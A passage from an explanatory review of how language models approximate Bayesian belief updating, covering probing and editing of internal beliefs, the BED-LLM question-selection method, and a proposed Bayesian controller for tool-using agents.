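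The two models also made different kinds of mistakes. When the model trained on guesses disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it gave the Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. The other model's figures were 48% and 26%. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change either model's agreement with the Assistant, as one would expect of a Bayesian when the traveller's preferences are fixed.

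Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for the models' beliefs by training linear probes to estimate the traveller's weights from the activations. Beliefs became readable in the middle layers of both fine-tuned models, but not in the original model. However, recommendations were not generally more Bayesian in conversations where the decoded beliefs were more accurate, so the probes alone could not show that the models used these beliefs.

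The third test therefore changed the belief. The researchers averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the evidence strongly indicated one preference, such as a liking for low prices. They blended this average into the model's activations at 33 tokens in eight layers, then compared its next recommendation with the one the Bayesian Assistant would make from the new belief. They gave equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not, so a model that ignored the edit would score about 0.50 at best.

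The model trained on guesses scored 0.77, while a random edit of the same size hardly affected its answers. This result meets part of the stricter test for an internal posterior. However, the experiment ended with the next recommendation, so it does not show whether the model would combine the altered belief correctly with later evidence. An edit at a single token and layer had no effect. In the upper layers, probes could still read the belief, but editing it there no longer changed the answer.

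Tsvilodub and colleagues also swapped beliefs between the two models. Beliefs from the model trained on guesses raised the other model's score from 0.52 to 0.61. Giving the model trained on guesses the other model's beliefs lowered its score from 0.77 to 0.61. If the models had differed only in the quality of their beliefs, the first swap should have raised the score to 0.77. Training on guesses therefore seems to have improved both the beliefs and the model's use of them. Some of the shortfall might also come from putting one model's activations into another, which may encode the same belief slightly differently.

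For the last test, the researchers passed each model's decoded belief to a program that chose the flight by the Bayesian Assistant's formula. This increased agreement by only 0.02 for the model trained on guesses, which is why the title calls it as Bayesian as its beliefs allow. Agreement rose by 0.09 for the other model, so its own choices had made less use of its decoded belief. But if the probe missed part of a model's belief, the model could have had better information than the program received, and its choices would then fall further short of what that information allowed.

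Tsvilodub and colleagues judge that the model trained on guesses only partly meets the third and fourth requirements, and that the other model meets neither. To investigate how the better model combined its evidence, they restricted its attention in two ways. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56 with a pattern that suits a running posterior, updated after each round, but only to 0.68 with a pattern that suits gathering the evidence from all rounds at once. This fits Li and colleagues' proposal that some models re-read their evidence for each answer. But both restrictions lowered agreement, so neither pattern fully describes the calculation.

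### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

A developer can instead leave the weights alone and have ordinary software keep track of the probabilities. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) does this for Twenty Questions and for learning people's taste in films. The language model proposes candidate answers and questions to ask, and estimates how likely each reply would be if a given candidate were correct. A program maintains the list of candidates and selects the next question.

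It selects the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty that the reply should bring:

EIG(x) = H(reply to x) − average of H(reply to x, given the candidate)

Here x is a question, H is entropy, and the average runs over the remaining candidates. In an invented example from the paper, the hidden answer is a celebrity. The reply to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Knowing who the celebrity is would reduce that to 0.17, so the gain is 0.80 bits. The reply to a question about whether the celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal has an entropy of 0.89 bits. Knowing who the celebrity is would reduce that only to 0.88, so the reply would provide almost no information about who it is.

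BED-LLM's updating is much cruder than Bayes' rule. It removes any candidate that would have made an earlier reply too unlikely, then gives the rest equal probabilities. In the earlier otter and bear example, the otter's posterior should be 0.85, but BED-LLM would give each animal 0.50 unless it had removed the bear. Choudhury and colleagues explain that a full Bayesian update would need too many calls to the language model.

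Even this rough method worked well. The table gives the percentage of games that GPT-4o won, with 100 hidden answers in each category:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for the next question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The same, with written reasoning first | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| BED-LLM with the model's own unfiltered beliefs | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

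Across six models, BED-LLM's win rate was on average 37.4 percentage points higher than that of simple prompting. Without the step that removes candidates contradicting earlier replies (third row), the method did worse than simple prompting for animals and things. Calculating the best question can therefore give worse results than not calculating it when the underlying beliefs are incoherent. BED-LLM's advantage was smaller for film recommendations, where the hidden answer was a paragraph about someone's taste.

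### A Bayesian controller

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend the idea from games to agents that call tools and other models. They argue that language models need not be Bayesian themselves, provided that the software directing them makes decisions consistent with Bayesian reasoning. Their proposed controller keeps probabilities for whatever matters to the decision, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests. It treats each message from a model or tool as evidence:

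new P(y) ∝ old P(y) × P(z | y)^α

Here y is a possible outcome, z is the message, and α is a reliability weight. A weight of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a smaller one reduces the effect of a source that is noisy or repeats what another has already reported.

For example, suppose the code has an even chance of working, and a model reviewing it is four times as likely to approve it if it works than if it doesn't. With α = 1, an approval raises the probability that the code works to 0.80. A second approval from the same model, treated as independent, would raise it to 0.94. But if the model just repeated its first judgement, the correct probability is still 0.80.

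Counting the same evidence twice could affect what the agent does next. Suppose releasing faulty code causes a loss of 100 and withholding working code causes a loss of 20. If the probability that the code works is 0.80, the expected loss is 20 for releasing it and 16 for withholding it, so a perfect test is worth up to 16. At 0.94, the expected loss from releasing it is about 6, so the test is worth only about 6. If running the test uses up 10, the controller should run it at 0.80, but a controller that reached 0.94 by double counting would skip it and release the code.

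Papamarkou and colleagues recognize this danger and recommend fitting the likelihoods and reliability weights to records of past outcomes. They support their proposal with arguments and worked designs, but they do not report an experiment in which such a controller outperforms a prompted agent.

### Choosing between the two approaches

Qiu and colleagues made a small direct comparison between training a model and giving part of its task to a program. They asked models to rate a traveller's preferences and had a program choose the flight from these ratings. Before training, the program raised Gemma's accuracy from 37% to 48%. After training on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, Gemma was right 76% of the time when it chose for itself and 72% when the program chose, so the program had compensated for a weakness that training largely removed. When Gemma was also trained on the Assistant's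 preference estimates, the two figures rose to 78% and 79%, which shows that the approaches can be combined.

Training requires access to a model's weights and a teacher program that can calculate good guesses. When the teacher's prior was the opposite of Gemma's initial assumptions about travellers, Gemma's final accuracy was 66% instead of 76%. After training, the model can answer without extra software, and it may apply what it learned to tasks like shopping that nobody can specify in full. But its beliefs remain in its activations, where a user can't check them.

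An external program works with closed models and keeps a record that people can inspect. But somebody has to decide which hypotheses it considers and how to estimate the likelihoods, and the extra calls to the model add time and expense at every step.

Reasoning models may make some of this software unnecessary, as Filbry and colleagues' comparison with BED-LLM suggested. Choudhury and colleagues tested six models in their main experiments, none of them trained specifically to reason, so the large gains they found may not carry over to current systems. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian teaching would help reasoning models.

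Papamarkou and colleagues concede there is little evidence that prompted agents are limited by the lack of an explicit probability calculation, especially on short tasks where mistakes are easy to correct. They expect a controller to matter more in long tasks with many tools and serious consequences for errors. A controller would still have one advantage even if a model reasoned perfectly within each conversation, because a model with fixed weights starts a new conversation with no record of how often a tool failed in earlier ones, unless some program has kept count.
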